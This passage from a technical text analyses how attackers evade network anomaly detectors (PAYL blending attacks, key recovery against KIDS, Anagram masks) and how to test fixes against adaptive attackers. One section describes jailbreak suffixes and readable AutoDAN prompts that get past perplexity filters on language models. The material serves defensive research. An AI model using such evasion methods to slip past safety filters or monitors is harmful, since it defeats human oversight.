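Checking length also works better against some attacks than others. A buffer overflow sends a program more data than the program has set aside room for, so the attacker cannot make the input shorter than the buffer. A spammer or someone writing a prompt usually has no such minimum. Even for an overflow, the detector has to measure the right length. PAYL raises an alarm for packets of unusual length, but Fogla and colleagues attacked it with an overflow that needed about 10 KB of data, sent in packets of lengths common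 in normal traffic.

### Blending attacks on PAYL

That attack was part of a test of whether byte pairs protect PAYL better than single bytes. Pairs look like a much stronger constraint because there are 65,536 of them, compared with 256 byte values, and an attacker who matches the pairs also matches the single bytes.

Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target, or has help from an insider, and can watch normal traffic to the target. The attacker knows how PAYL works and can build an approximate copy of its profile from this traffic. The attacker doesn't know the exact threshold but can estimate it from the false-positive rates that defenders usually accept.

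In principle, the attack has two parts. It first encodes the malicious code so that bytes that are common in the code become bytes that are common in normal traffic, and then it adds padding to correct what is left. The encoding reduces the amount of padding. Without it, any byte that the attack uses too often has to be diluted by everything else. If f̂(x) is the frequency of byte x in the encoded attack and f(x) is its frequency in normal traffic, the shortest payload that matches the profile exactly is longer than the encoded attack by a factor of

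δ = max f̂(x) / f(x), taken over all the bytes in the profile

If the most overused byte makes up 6% of the attack and 2% of normal traffic, the payload must be three times as long to match normal traffic exactly. A good encoding keeps this ratio, δ, close to 1.

The attacker cannot disguise the whole attack, because the bytes that trigger the vulnerability must stay unchanged and the payload also needs a small decoder and its table. In this case the trigger took up 99 bytes at the start of the request, about 24% of a 418-byte packet but only 7% of a 1,460-byte packet. The larger packet therefore leaves far more room for padding.

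The researchers collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, or 4,356,565 packets, and gave the attacker the last day. They repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen day for the attacker. They tested an attack on a flaw in Windows Media Services, using packets of 418, 730 and 1,460 bytes. As a baseline they used CLET, a public tool that adds padding but does not choose an encoding to match normal traffic. PAYL could detect every CLET attack.

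The attacker needed very little traffic to learn the profile. The researchers stopped the learning once new packets hardly changed the profile. This took 8 packets for single bytes at the two shorter lengths and 14 at the longest, and between 18 and 40 for byte pairs. The learned profile was not very accurate, but PAYL has to tolerate some variation in harmless packets, so it tolerates the same variation in an attack. Fogla and colleagues point out that one normal packet would be enough in theory, because an attack with exactly the same statistics as a packet that PAYL accepts will also get through.

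The next table shows how many packets the attacker had to spread the attack over to evade PAYL. In each pair, the first number is for the single-byte version and the second is for the byte-pair version. The researchers tried one encoding for the whole attack and a separate encoding for each packet, and the table gives whichever result was better for the attacker.

| False-positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
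|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Even a defender who accepted false alarms on a tenth of all harmless packets would have missed the attack. Fogla and colleagues concluded that byte pairs were only marginally more effective than single bytes and needed a much larger model. Even a marginal advantage is hard to see by the measure in the table. The attacker needed more packets against the pair version in three of the twelve settings, but fewer in four.

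The attack scored higher on byte pairs than on single bytes, but so did harmless traffic. For 730-byte packets and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold was about 144 for single bytes and 626 for pairs. The 418-byte training packets contained 106 different byte values but 4,325 different pairs, and new pairs kept appearing in normal traffic during collection. The defender had to set the threshold high enough to accept them, which cancelled most of the benefit of the extra constraint.

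These results come from one attack and one department's traffic, and the attacker's sample came from the same network as the training data. The researchers tested only the first version of PAYL, although they believed the attack would also work on a later one. The result is still a serious problem for PAYL, because the attacker did not have to be unusually powerful.

A more promising feature would measure the parts of an attack that the attacker cannot disguise. Fogla and colleagues mention detectors that look for executable code in network traffic, including one by Toth and Kruegel that measures the longest run of bytes a computer could execute as instructions. Normal web requests contain only very short runs. Such detectors might catch the blending attack unless the attacker combines it with other evasion techniques, but they need more computation per packet than a detector that only counts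 bytes, which can make them too slow for a fast network.

### A hard problem that attackers could solve

Finding the best encoding for byte pairs is difficult because changing the code for one byte affects every pair that contains it. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) formally examined whether a defender could rely on this difficulty for protection.

Fogla and Lee represented a detector as a finite automaton, which is a map of the bytes that may follow one another in normal traffic. The attacker needs an encoding under which both the encoded attack and its decoding key use only sequences the automaton permits. They proved that deciding whether such an encoding exists is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

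The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem in which the task is to make a list of conditions true at once, each involving three true-or-false variables. Fogla and Lee turn each variable into a choice between two encodings of a byte. Each condition becomes a stretch of the map that the attack can cross only if its encoding makes that condition true. Anyone who could always find a blending attack quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem remains hard even if the attacker may break a fixed share of the rules, or if the encoding combines the attack with a repeating key instead of substituting one byte for another.

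None of this protected PAYL. For single bytes, Fogla and Lee rewrote the search as an integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve. On a 2 GHz processor, the software took 6.5 seconds on average and found encodings within 0.2% of the best possible. For byte pairs they used hill climbing, which starts with a random encoding and repeatedly makes the change that helps most. Running 25,000 steps took about ten minutes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, two 730-byte packets were enough to evade the single-byte version, and three to evade the pair version.

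The hardness result did not help because it concerns the worst case. Its proof constructs a special detector whose map contains a logic puzzle, and profiles of real web traffic are not built that way. Cryptographers face the same issue, so they look for problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

NP-completeness also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but there are only 256 byte values. The attacker needs only an encoding that scores below the threshold, not the best one, and the threshold has to be high enough to let harmless traffic through. The simple method from the earlier experiments had already found encodings for single bytes that were almost as good as those from the optimisation software.

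To rely on computational difficulty, a defender would have to show that ordinary instances are hard with the detector's actual traffic and threshold. The proof does not show this, and the experiments suggest that in PAYL's case they are not.

### Removing noisy features

If noisy features force the threshold up, removing them may help more than adding new ones. Fogla and Lee proposed ignoring byte pairs that contribute a lot to the scores of normal packets but little to those of blending attacks. The scores of normal packets would then fall further than those of the attacks, so the defender could lower the threshold without many more false alarms.

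In *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Fogla (2007) tested a related idea, combining correlated features into new, uncorrelated ones and keeping the 20% that varied least in normal traffic. Analysts often discard such features, but they are useful to an anomaly detector because deviations are easy to notice in a measurement that is nearly constant in harmless traffic.

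With these features, attackers needed considerably larger attacks to evade the single-byte detector, and the byte-pair detector also improved. Both detectors became slower, however. To check 100,000 packets, the single-byte detector took 13.7 seconds instead of 6.3, and the byte-pair detector took 1,225 seconds instead of 786. The improved byte-pair detector handles about 82 packets a second, which would have been enough for the average load in the department's 2004 recording, but not for a busy network.

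Fogla reports results for attacks he had built to evade the original PAYL, but not for attacks built with the improved method. He says the latter matched the detector's profile less well because the attacker's small sample of traffic produced different features. This is plausible, and it would mean that the new features made the profile harder to copy, but an attacker with more traffic might not have this problem.

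He also considered deleting from the model the byte pairs that blending attacks use most, so that the detector would treat them as abnormal. He advised against it. Normal packets use many of the same pairs, so false alarms would increase, and an attacker who learned which pairs were missing could avoid them.

### Combining several models

A defender can train several models and combine their votes instead of putting every feature into one score. The attacker then has to evade most of the models at once. *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, by Perdisci, Gu and Lee, describes a detector of this kind built from 11 models. The first model counts pairs of adjacent bytes, the second counts pairs with one byte between them, and so on up to a gap of ten bytes.

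The gaps give the detector information about longer sequences without counting them directly. There are 16,777,216 possible sequences of three bytes, and most would never appear in training even if they were harmless. To reduce the number of features further, the researchers merged the 65,536 pairs in each model into 40 groups. Each model is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the normal examples. The detector raises an alarm when a packet falls outside the boundaries of at least six of the 11 models.

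They trained it on one day of requests to their department's web server and measured false alarms on the next four days, which contained 1,315,433 packets. The test attacks were 17 ordinary or disguised attacks and one blending attack designed to evade byte-pair PAYL.

| Detector | False-positive rate when catching the 17 other attacks | False-positive rate when catching all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-byte PAYL | 0.15% | 4.02% |
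| Byte-pair PAYL | 0.018% | Missed the blending attack even at 11.25% |
| 11 models combined | 0.004% | 0.49% |

The combined detector is clearly better on this test, but catching the last attack, the blending attack, meant accepting many more false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.004% means about 50 false alarms over the four days. The setting that caught the blending attack produced about 6,500, or 1,600 a day. The next lower setting tested produced about 250 a day and still missed the attack.

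Perdisci and colleagues also found that a single PAYL-style model of adjacent pairs, with the pairs merged into only ten groups, caught all 18 attacks at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. It did better than the vote of 11 models even though an attacker would have only one model to evade, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They warn that this single model may still be easy to evade, and they are probably right. The same doubt applies to the combined detector, because the blending attack was designed for a different target. Catching it is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who knows about the 11 models and designs an attack for them.

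In slides about the work, Perdisci and colleagues explain that such an attacker could evade the detector without tackling each of the 11 models separately, by matching the normal frequencies of seven-byte sequences. These determine the frequencies of all byte pairs with gaps of zero to five, which covers six of the 11 models, a majority. They argue that the existing method for building blending attacks is unlikely to match these frequencies. However, padding copied from real requests already contains normal seven-byte sequences, so the main obstacle is the part of the payload that carries out the attack.

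The false alarms also suggest that the models have a lot in common. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of harmless packets and their mistakes were independent, six or more would flag the same harmless packet about once in two billion packets. But when the researchers set each model to reject 1% of the training packets, the combined detector flagged about one harmless packet in 200. Most of the models flag the same unusual uploads, and for the same reason a packet that gets past one model will often get past the rest.

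Voting does not help when the models are too similar. Perdisci and colleagues also combined 11 PAYL-style models without merging any pairs. They scored detection over all false-positive rates up to 10%, where 1 is perfect. The combination scored 0.92, while the adjacent-pair model alone scored 0.97.

The voting rule also affects false alarms. If any one of 11 independent models could raise an alarm, and each had a 1% false-positive rate, the whole detector's rate would be 10.5%. Requiring a majority avoids this increase but lets an attack through even when five models flag it. Fogla expected combined models to produce more false alarms in general, because new kinds of harmless traffic may not fit most of them. Fogla and colleagues had raised the related problem of overfitting, where a detector with too many features learns chance patterns in its training data and then treats ordinary variation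 as an attack. Another option is to choose the features at random and keep the choice secret, but this has its own problems.

Later work on combined models made more cautious claims about blending attacks. Ariu and Giacinto (2009), in *McPAD*, describe another detector built from several one-class models. They report very accurate detection of attacks that carry executable code, even at very low false-positive rates, but claim a relatively high detection rate against advanced blending attacks only "in some cases".

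### Perplexity and length in prompt filters

Prompt filters went through a similar cycle in 2023, but much faster. Researchers had found that an automated search could produce strings of apparent gibberish that, added to the end of a harmful request, made a language model answer it. The gibberish was an obvious thing to look for. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured it with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Perplexity shows how surprising a text is to such a model:

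perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The prompts with gibberish had extremely high perplexity, but so did many harmless prompts, so a simple threshold caused too many false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens. This classifier resolved the false alarms and detected most of the attacks in their test set.

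Length is a sensible second feature because padding dilutes perplexity just as it dilutes the KIDS score. In an invented example, 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000 follow a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 450. If the attacker writes 180 tokens of ordinary text instead of 20, the prompt's perplexity drops to about 37. A classifier that also uses length can apply a stricter perplexity limit to long prompts, but the attacker controls both the length and the ordinary text.

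More importantly, the attack did not need high perplexity, which was a side effect of the search method. By the end of 2023, two groups had independently published methods called AutoDAN that produced readable prompts, and both reported that these prompts could get past perplexity filters. People who wrote manipulative prompts by hand had never needed gibberish. The filter was still somewhat useful against copied gibberish strings, which took attackers no effort to try, but it could not serve as a general defence against harmful prompts.

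### Attacks on the added detector

An attacker may want to trigger an added model instead of evading it. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes this approach for text classifiers paired with a second model that detects manipulated text. The attack changes a text so that the detector reports manipulation while the main classifier still gives the right answer. In tests with several classifiers and detectors, the attack reduced the detectors' accuracy by between 20 and 71 percentage points, while the main classifier's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

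This counts as a success for the attacker, even though the classifier is still right and the text has been altered, because of how people respond to the alarm. Someone who repeatedly sees the detector flag texts that the classifier handled correctly will start to ignore it, and may then ignore a warning about a text that did fool the classifier. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, the attacker can instead use the detector to stop harmless messages. In the terms of Barreno and colleagues, the attacker is using a model added to protect integrity to attack availability.

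The defender therefore needs to decide how to respond to the added model's alarms before installing it. *RedHerring Attack* proposes checking how confident the models are before acting on an alarm. This check needs no retraining and greatly improved the detectors' accuracy. But confidence also depends on the text, so an attacker who knows about the check can try to change the confidence too.

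## Keeping part of the detector secret

The attacks on PAYL worked because the attacker knew what the detector measured, and someone who knew about all 11 of Perdisci and colleagues' models would find them easier to evade. So a defender may reasonably try to withhold this information, but must decide how much to withhold and consider whether attackers can work it out anyway.

### Hiding a key instead of the method

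Keeping the whole method secret is difficult because attackers can buy the product, talk to former staff or study how it responds. RealSecure, a commercial intrusion detector, used unpublished signatures to recognise attacks. Researchers reverse-engineered enough of them to build attacks that evaded it. They had also evaded Snort, an open-source detector whose signatures anyone can read.

Cryptographers have long designed ciphers so that only the key has to stay secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six principles for practical ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. If someone steals the key, its owner can replace it without redesigning the cipher. Publishing the method also lets other people look for its weaknesses.

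In *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*, Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed that each site run the same public detection method with a different secret key, which would be the set of delimiters. An attacker would know how the detector learns from normal traffic but not what it had learned at a particular site.

### Delimiters as a key

The idea came from a search for the best delimiters. Spaces, slashes and other punctuation marks divide web requests into recognisable words, but an anomaly detector can use any words that recur in harmless traffic, even meaningless ones. If the letter "e" is a delimiter, "/index.html" contains the words "/ind" and "x.html", which recur as reliably as "index" and "html" do.

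The 2008 detector was simpler than KIDS. It scored each packet by the percentage of its words that had never occurred in training. Mrdovic compared delimiters chosen for web traffic with random sets of delimiters drawn from 119 byte values. The test used a week of normal traffic and 15 attacks built from seven known vulnerabilities.

| Delimiters | Words learned | Harmless packets scoring above 20 | Score of one unusual harmless packet | Lowest score of any attack packet |
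|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen for web traffic | 33,000 | 1 to 10 a day | 64 | 55 |
| 20 random | 42,000 | 20 in total | 47 | 55 |
| 15 random | 50,000 | 31 in total | 51 | 56 |

With a threshold of 20, the detector caught every attack whichever of these delimiter sets it used, and it raised only a few false alarms a day. Random delimiters made the model larger but did not noticeably harm detection. Mrdovic repeated the test with several other random sets and got similar results.

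KIDS, which Mrdovic and Drazenovic published two years later, kept the secret delimiters but scored words and transitions by how rare they were in training. They tested it with 120 random keys on 12 days of university traffic and 17 attacks, and again found similar detection across keys. This is good evidence that a site can choose its delimiters at random, but it doesn't show that the choice stops evasion, because the attacks came from existing tools and nobody had adapted them to the detector.

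The 2008 paper gives what it calls a small and simplified example of evasion. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, exploits one flaw in the Apache web server with a request that includes six stretches of random letters and digits, up to 88 characters in all. The exploit works whatever these stretches contain, so an attacker who knows the delimiters can fill them with familiar words and lower the score. The example changes only these stretches and leaves the encoded exploit code as it was.

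### Padding without the key

However, an attacker can produce familiar words without knowing the delimiters. Text copied from a normal request will contain normal words and transitions under any key, except perhaps for a word cut off at each end. The attacker can get such text by visiting the website with an ordinary browser and copying the requests it sends, without intercepting anyone else's traffic.

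The key does hide how the detector will divide the exploit itself. Suppose the attacker expects the exploit to become three to six unseen words, depending on the delimiters. With KIDS scoring, a threshold of 0.2 and very common padding, a payload with three adjacent unseen words in the middle passes if it has at least 17 words in total, and one with six passes if it has at least 30. An attacker who doesn't know the key can plan for six by adding 10 more words of copied text than three would need.

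A key is more useful if the exploit has to be long and there is little room for padding. The attacker may then need to encode the exploit so that it contains familiar words. This is much easier for an attacker who knows the delimiters, so it still matters whether the key stays secret.

### Recovering the delimiters

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who can send requests to KIDS and observe its responses needs only a small number of queries to recover the secret key. They considered one attacker who sees the anomaly score and another who sees only whether the detector accepts the request.

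The scoring rule makes it possible to construct a simple attack of this kind for each setting. In the example below, the attacker copies a normal 20-word request whose words and transitions each occurred 1,000 times in training, and adds text to the end. For simplicity, the added text starts a new word.

First, the attacker needs a filler character that is not a delimiter. Adding 15 copies of the letter "q" gives the detector one unseen word, which raises the score to about 0.010. If "q" were a delimiter, the added text would contain no words and the score would not change, so the attacker would try another letter.

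The attacker then tests every other byte value. To test the exclamation mark, for example, the attacker adds

qqq!qqq!qqq!qqq

This is also 15 bytes long. If the exclamation mark is not a delimiter, the detector again finds one unseen word and the score is again about 0.010. If it is a delimiter, the detector finds four unseen words and the score is about 0.12. One query therefore shows whether one byte value is a delimiter. The attack takes 257 queries: one for the original request, one for the filler and 255 for the remaining byte values.

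Few detectors show their scores to outsiders, but any detector that blocks requests reveals its verdicts. An attacker who sees only verdicts first has to bring the request close to the threshold. The upper limit on word length helps the attacker do this, because KIDS cuts a long run of "q" into 16-byte words. The attacker can therefore add one unseen word at a time without knowing any delimiter. With a threshold of 0.2, the request passes with five such words and fails with six.

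| Text added to the 20-word request | Unseen words | Score | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 copies of "q" | 5 | 0.17 | No |
| 96 copies of "q" | 6 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 64 copies of "q" and a test string whose candidate byte is not a delimiter | 5 | 0.17 | No |
| 64 copies of "q" and a test string whose candidate byte is a delimiter | 8 | 0.34 | Yes |

The attacker now knows that a blocked test string contains a delimiter. Finding the threshold took six queries and testing the bytes takes 255, for a total of 261. Hiding the score adds only four queries to the attack.

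The attack works only if the attacker can see some response. A detector that only logs alarms and lets every request through provides none, unless the site's staff react in a way the attacker can see. Defenders who use a key should therefore consider the information that blocking gives attackers as well as the harm it prevents.

### Why the number of keys did not help

KIDS appears to have plenty of keys, since 20 delimiters can be chosen from 256 byte values in about 2⁹⁸ ways. An attacker who had to guess the whole set at once, and learned only whether the guess was right, would need about five trillion years on average to find it at a billion guesses a second.

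But the attacker can test each byte separately by checking how the KIDS score changes, so the work grows with the number of byte values, not the number of sets. Similarly, a combination lock with four wheels has 10,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit.

Adding more delimiters would not solve this. Using 40 instead of 20 would greatly increase the number of possible keys, but the attacker would still have to test the same 255 bytes. The random keys in the 2008 test came from a smaller range, which gave about 2⁷⁴ possible sets of 20, but an attacker would have to test only 118 bytes after choosing a filler.

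The size of the key limits how quickly an attacker can recover it. A random set of 20 delimiters contains about 98 bits of information, and each yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, so an attack that relies on verdicts alone needs at least about 98 queries on average to identify the set exactly. The simple attack above is within a factor of three of that minimum, so a more sophisticated attack could not improve on it much and would hardly be necessary.

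Cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct key is no more useful than a completely wrong one. Changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output bits, and an attacker cannot trace those changes back to the bit. In KIDS, by contrast, changing one delimiter affects only the words that contain that byte. The detector works well with random delimiters partly because their effects are simple and separate, but the same property lets an attacker recover them.

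### Length limits against the queries

The test strings above contain runs of meaningless letters, so a defender might try to stop them by limiting word and payload lengths, or by using those lengths as features. Length does help the attacker, because a longer payload has room for more copies of the candidate byte, which makes the difference between a delimiter and an ordinary byte larger and easier to measure. Long runs of filler also make the threshold easy to find.

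But the attacker only needs a difference large enough to cross the threshold. Suppose the defender adopts the 15-word cap from the earlier example, which was already too low for ordinary browsers. The attacker can stay within the cap by copying eight common words, then adding 16 copies of "q" and a test string. If the candidate byte is not a delimiter, the payload has ten words and scores 0.18, so it passes. If the byte is a delimiter, the payload has 13 words and scores 0.64, so the detector blocks it.

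Lowering the maximum word length would work no better. If the maximum were eight bytes, the attacker could shorten the test string to "qqq!qqq", which is either one unseen word or two. Using length as a feature would force the attacker to choose a total length that is common in normal traffic, but most of the payload is already copied from normal traffic.

A cap on query length could still stop a particular key-recovery program that sends longer queries. That may be useful for a week while the defender prepares something better. It would not protect the key against an attacker who knows about the cap, because the detector would still respond differently to each delimiter. A more robust fix would have to remove that difference or hide it from the attacker.

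### Limiting queries and changing the key

Preventing the attacker from seeing enough responses is the easier of the two. The verdict-only attack triggers 21 alarms, one while finding the threshold and one for each delimiter. Someone reading the alarms would quickly notice a series of near-identical requests, each with a different byte between the same letters. An attacker can use different filler for each query, but the attack still has to trigger the alarms.

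On a busy site, 21 extra alarms may not attract attention. The 2008 detector, with random delimiters and a threshold of 20, already raised three or four false alarms a day. An attacker who spread the queries over two weeks would add fewer than two a day. Blocking an address after its first alarm would force the attacker to use about 21 addresses, which is inconvenient but not expensive.

The defender can also change the key. Being able to replace a compromised key is one of the main advantages of Kerckhoffs' principle, and a site that changes its delimiters every day makes yesterday's answers useless. But the attacker can collect the answers quickly, since 261 queries take less than four and a half hours at one a minute and less than five minutes at one a second.

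Changing delimiters is also more work than changing a password. The detector has to learn a new set of words from normal traffic, and in the 2008 test the number of learned words levelled off only after 96 hours. A site can avoid this delay by keeping its training traffic and re-splitting it with the new key, but then it has to store and protect four days of its users' requests. It also has to update the stored traffic periodically, or the new model will treat recent changes in harmless traffic as anomalies.

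The model needs as much protection as the key. No delimiter appears inside a word, so anyone who obtains the list of learned words can look for the bytes missing from it. A few other bytes may also be missing because they are rare in web traffic, but few candidates would remain. An attacker who obtained a carelessly stored backup of the model would not need to query the detector to find the key.

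### Anagram's secret positions

A detector can also hide which parts of a payload it examines. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo proposed this in *Anagram* for the successor to PAYL, which researchers had shown was vulnerable to blending attacks.

Anagram looks at sequences of several bytes instead of the frequencies of single ones. During training it records every distinct n-gram in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can check whether it contains an item. The filter never forgets an n-gram it has stored, but it occasionally mistakes a new one for one it knows. The score of a packet is

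score = N / T

where N is the number of n-grams in the packet that did not occur in training and T is the total number of n-grams. A second Bloom filter holds n-grams from known attacks, and these increase the score further.

Unlike KIDS, Anagram ignores how often each n-gram occurred in training, because there is rarely enough training traffic to count long sequences reliably. In 90 hours of traffic to a web server at Columbia, about a third of the distinct five-byte sequences occurred only once. Wang and colleagues compared versions with and without counts on a further 72 hours of traffic and several real worms and viruses. The next table shows the lowest false-positive rate at which each version detected every attack.

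| Length of n-gram | Counting occurrences | Recording only presence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 5 bytes | 0.089% | 0.006% |
| 7 bytes | 0.308% | 0.009% |

Recording only whether a sequence appeared was far more accurate than counting how often it appeared, and five-byte sequences worked best. The three-byte version that kept counts did particularly badly because every three-byte sequence in one of the attacks, aimed at a web forum, was common in normal traffic.

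This design also defeats the padding that evaded PAYL. Bytes chosen to match a frequency profile can appear in any order, so they form many sequences that never occurred in training, and adding them raises the score. But text copied from real requests contains familiar sequences as well as familiar bytes. Because Anagram divides by T, such text dilutes the attack as it does in KIDS. If a 1,000-byte packet has 100 bytes of unfamiliar exploit code in the middle and copied text on both sides, about 10% of its five-byte sequences are new, compared with 100% if the exploit were alone.

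Wang and colleagues anticipated attacks designed to evade Anagram and proposed a random mask that determines which portions of a packet the detector scores. Attackers who don't know the mask can't be sure where to put the padding. For example, a mask might divide the packet at secret points into five stretches of 200 bytes. The highest of the five scores decides the outcome, so padding in other stretches doesn't hide the exploit. A stretch that contains the whole exploit scores up to 53%. If one of the secret points cuts the exploit in half, the stretch containing each half still scores about 26%.

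For unbroken stretches like these, a defender could get the same protection without a secret by scoring every overlapping 200-byte stretch of the packet. This takes more computation and probably raises more false alarms, because harmless packets also have unusual stretches. The mask is in effect a sample of these checks, and keeping it secret prevents the attacker from preparing for that sample alone.

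A mask that picks out scattered bytes is harder to imitate with open checks, but wherever the detector joins two separate pieces, it creates sequences of bytes that were not adjacent in the original packet. If the sequences are five bytes long, each join creates four. If the pieces are 20 bytes long, about a fifth of the sequences in a harmless packet will cross a join, and many of them will be new to the detector. The defender has to use longer pieces, which leave fewer possible masks, or train the detector with the same mask.

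### When a known mask is worse than none

A detector may score only a secret half of each packet, to save time or to make padding less predictable. If an attacker learns which half, the detector may be easier to evade than one that scores the whole packet. The attacker can put the entire exploit in the unscored half and fill the scored half with copied text, which brings the packet's score close to zero.

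Without a mask, the same attacker would have to dilute a 100-byte exploit in a payload of more than 2,000 bytes to get below a threshold of 5%, and that doesn't fit into one ordinary packet. The attacker would have to split the exploit across packets, which not every exploit allows, or find another way to lower the score. An attacker who knows the mask hardly needs any padding, even though the mask was supposed to make padding harder.

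An attacker can find the mask by sending queries, much as they can find the delimiters. They put unfamiliar bytes in one position of an otherwise normal packet, check whether the score changes, and move the bytes to the next position. A mask that includes or leaves out each of 1,000 positions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, but the attacker needs only about 1,000 tests, or fewer if the mask consists of long pieces. An attacker who sees only verdicts first has to bring the packet close to the threshold, as in KIDS.

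A defender who adopts a mask should therefore make sure that every byte counts towards the score of at least one portion, so that an attacker who learns the mask still can't hide an exploit completely. It also makes sense to test the detector against an attacker who knows the mask, and to compare the results with those of an unmasked version. If the masked version does worse, the defender has to be fairly confident that nobody will recover the mask.

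### Randomly spaced byte pairs

Fogla and colleagues suggested that a detector might resist their own blending attacks if its choice of features were secret. The detector would count pairs of bytes separated by randomly chosen distances instead of adjacent pairs. An attacker could match the frequencies of adjacent pairs perfectly and still get the other pairs wrong.

The secret is small if the detector uses only one distance. With 100 possible distances, an attacker could build a profile for each from sampled traffic and try to match the most likely ones. Using several distances gives more combinations but makes the model larger and may cause more false alarms, as byte pairs did in PAYL.

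Secrecy also matters less if one strategy works against every possible secret. Matching seven-byte sequences would defeat a majority of the 11 models, and it would also work here against any secret gap of up to five bytes. Copied text has normal pairs at every distance up to the length of the copied stretch. As with KIDS, the secret mainly affects the part of the payload that carries out the attack. It could be useful there because the encoding has to preserve the exploit while matching statistics that the attacker cannot see.

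### A fixed secret or a new choice each time

A detector can make a new random choice for every input, such as which mask to apply, instead of keeping one secret for months. An attacker cannot gradually learn a mask that changes with each packet, but can still learn how the detector behaves overall by averaging many responses.

The attacker can also try again. If an attack has a 10% chance of passing under a randomly chosen mask, it will take ten attempts on average, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Each failure may raise an alarm, so random masking is still useful against an exploit that a site's staff would recognise and block. It is less useful against spam, where the sender expects to lose most of the messages anyway. Random masking also makes harmless inputs near the threshold pass sometimes and fail at other times, which frustrates users and makes their complaints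 hard to investigate.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Diversification* (Taran, 2019) criticises one group of earlier defences for lacking a secret key that would give the defender an information advantage. It puts defences that add noise or randomly resize images in a separate group, because they use randomness but no key. The distinction is also useful for text and payload detectors, because a key gives the defender knowledge that the attacker lacks, whereas noise affects both alike. That advantage lasts only as long as the detector's responses don't reveal the key.

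A defender can use a long-term key to choose a different mask for each packet. The choice would look random to an outsider, but the defender could reproduce it when investigating an alarm. If the choice depended only on the key and the packet's content, sending the same packet twice would give the same result, so an attacker would have to change the packet before each new attempt. But changing one byte of padding might be enough, so this is a small obstacle unless the detector also limits the number of attempts.

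### Keyed learning

Keyed learning extends the idea behind KIDS beyond delimiters. The learning procedure is public, but the detector derives all its hidden parameters from one secret key by a precisely defined method. Depending on the detector, these parameters could include which features it uses, how it groups them and which examples each part of the model is trained on. The defender then has one key to protect and replace instead of a collection of undocumented settings.

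A wider key can also make the parameters harder to test separately. If the key determines both the delimiters and the words that the model ignores, a change in the score could come from either. But the attacker may still find a way to vary one while holding the other constant, so the number of hidden parameters is a poor measure of protection. The defender has to know how much an attacker can learn about each parameter from a response.

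For this reason, it helps to specify what the attacker can do and what counts as success. Keyed learning distinguishes a passive observer from attackers who can choose or modify data. Such attackers may want to find inputs that the detector misclassifies, reconstruct the classifier, or recover the key. Resistance to one of these attacks does not imply resistance to the others. For example, an attacker who sends copied padding to KIDS finds misclassified inputs without recovering the classifier or the key.

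Defining the attackers and their aims makes it possible to check a security claim, but it doesn't prove that a detector resists them. Cryptographers often prove resistance by showing that breaking a system would also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. A detector would need a similar argument about ordinary cases, since Fogla and Lee's worst-case proof didn't protect PAYL.

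That is difficult partly because a detector has to generalise. It should give similar scores to similar requests, or it would raise an alarm whenever a harmless user did something slightly different. A cipher does not have to generalise, so it can turn two nearly identical messages into outputs with no visible relation. An attacker can use the similarity between a detector's scores to work towards the threshold one small change at a time, whether or not the detector has a key.

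## Testing a fix against an attacker who knows it

Length caps, extra features and secret keys can all look effective at first, because the attack that prompted them stops working. To find out whether a fix will last, someone has to attack it while knowing how it works. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Write down the threat model.
2. Replay the old attack against the new detector.
3. Give the details of the fix to a tester, who designs a new attack for it.
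4. Check that each changed input still works as an attack.
5. Plot the detection rate against the amount of change, or the number of queries, that the attacker is allowed.
6. Measure the false-positive rate on harmless data that the defender has not used before.

It is tempting to stop after the second step, since the attack that caused the trouble no longer gets through.

### What replaying the old attack shows

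Replaying the old attack takes little time, and a fix that doesn't stop it can be rejected without further testing. But passing this test shows only that the detector now blocks that one attack. A rule that looked for the exact bytes of the old payload would pass, and the attacker could get round it by changing one byte.

An old attack may also fail only because its score was close to the threshold. Attackers have little reason to keep changing an input once it passes, so almost any adjustment to the detector can push the score back over the threshold.

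An adversarial example is an input, here an image, altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a proposed defence that blurred every image before the network classified it. With the blur, the network correctly classified 80% of the adversarial examples made without the blur in mind. Carlini and Wagner then treated the blur as part of the classifier and searched for images that fooled the two together. On average, they did not have to alter the images any more than before, so the blur gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it.

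### Stating the claim

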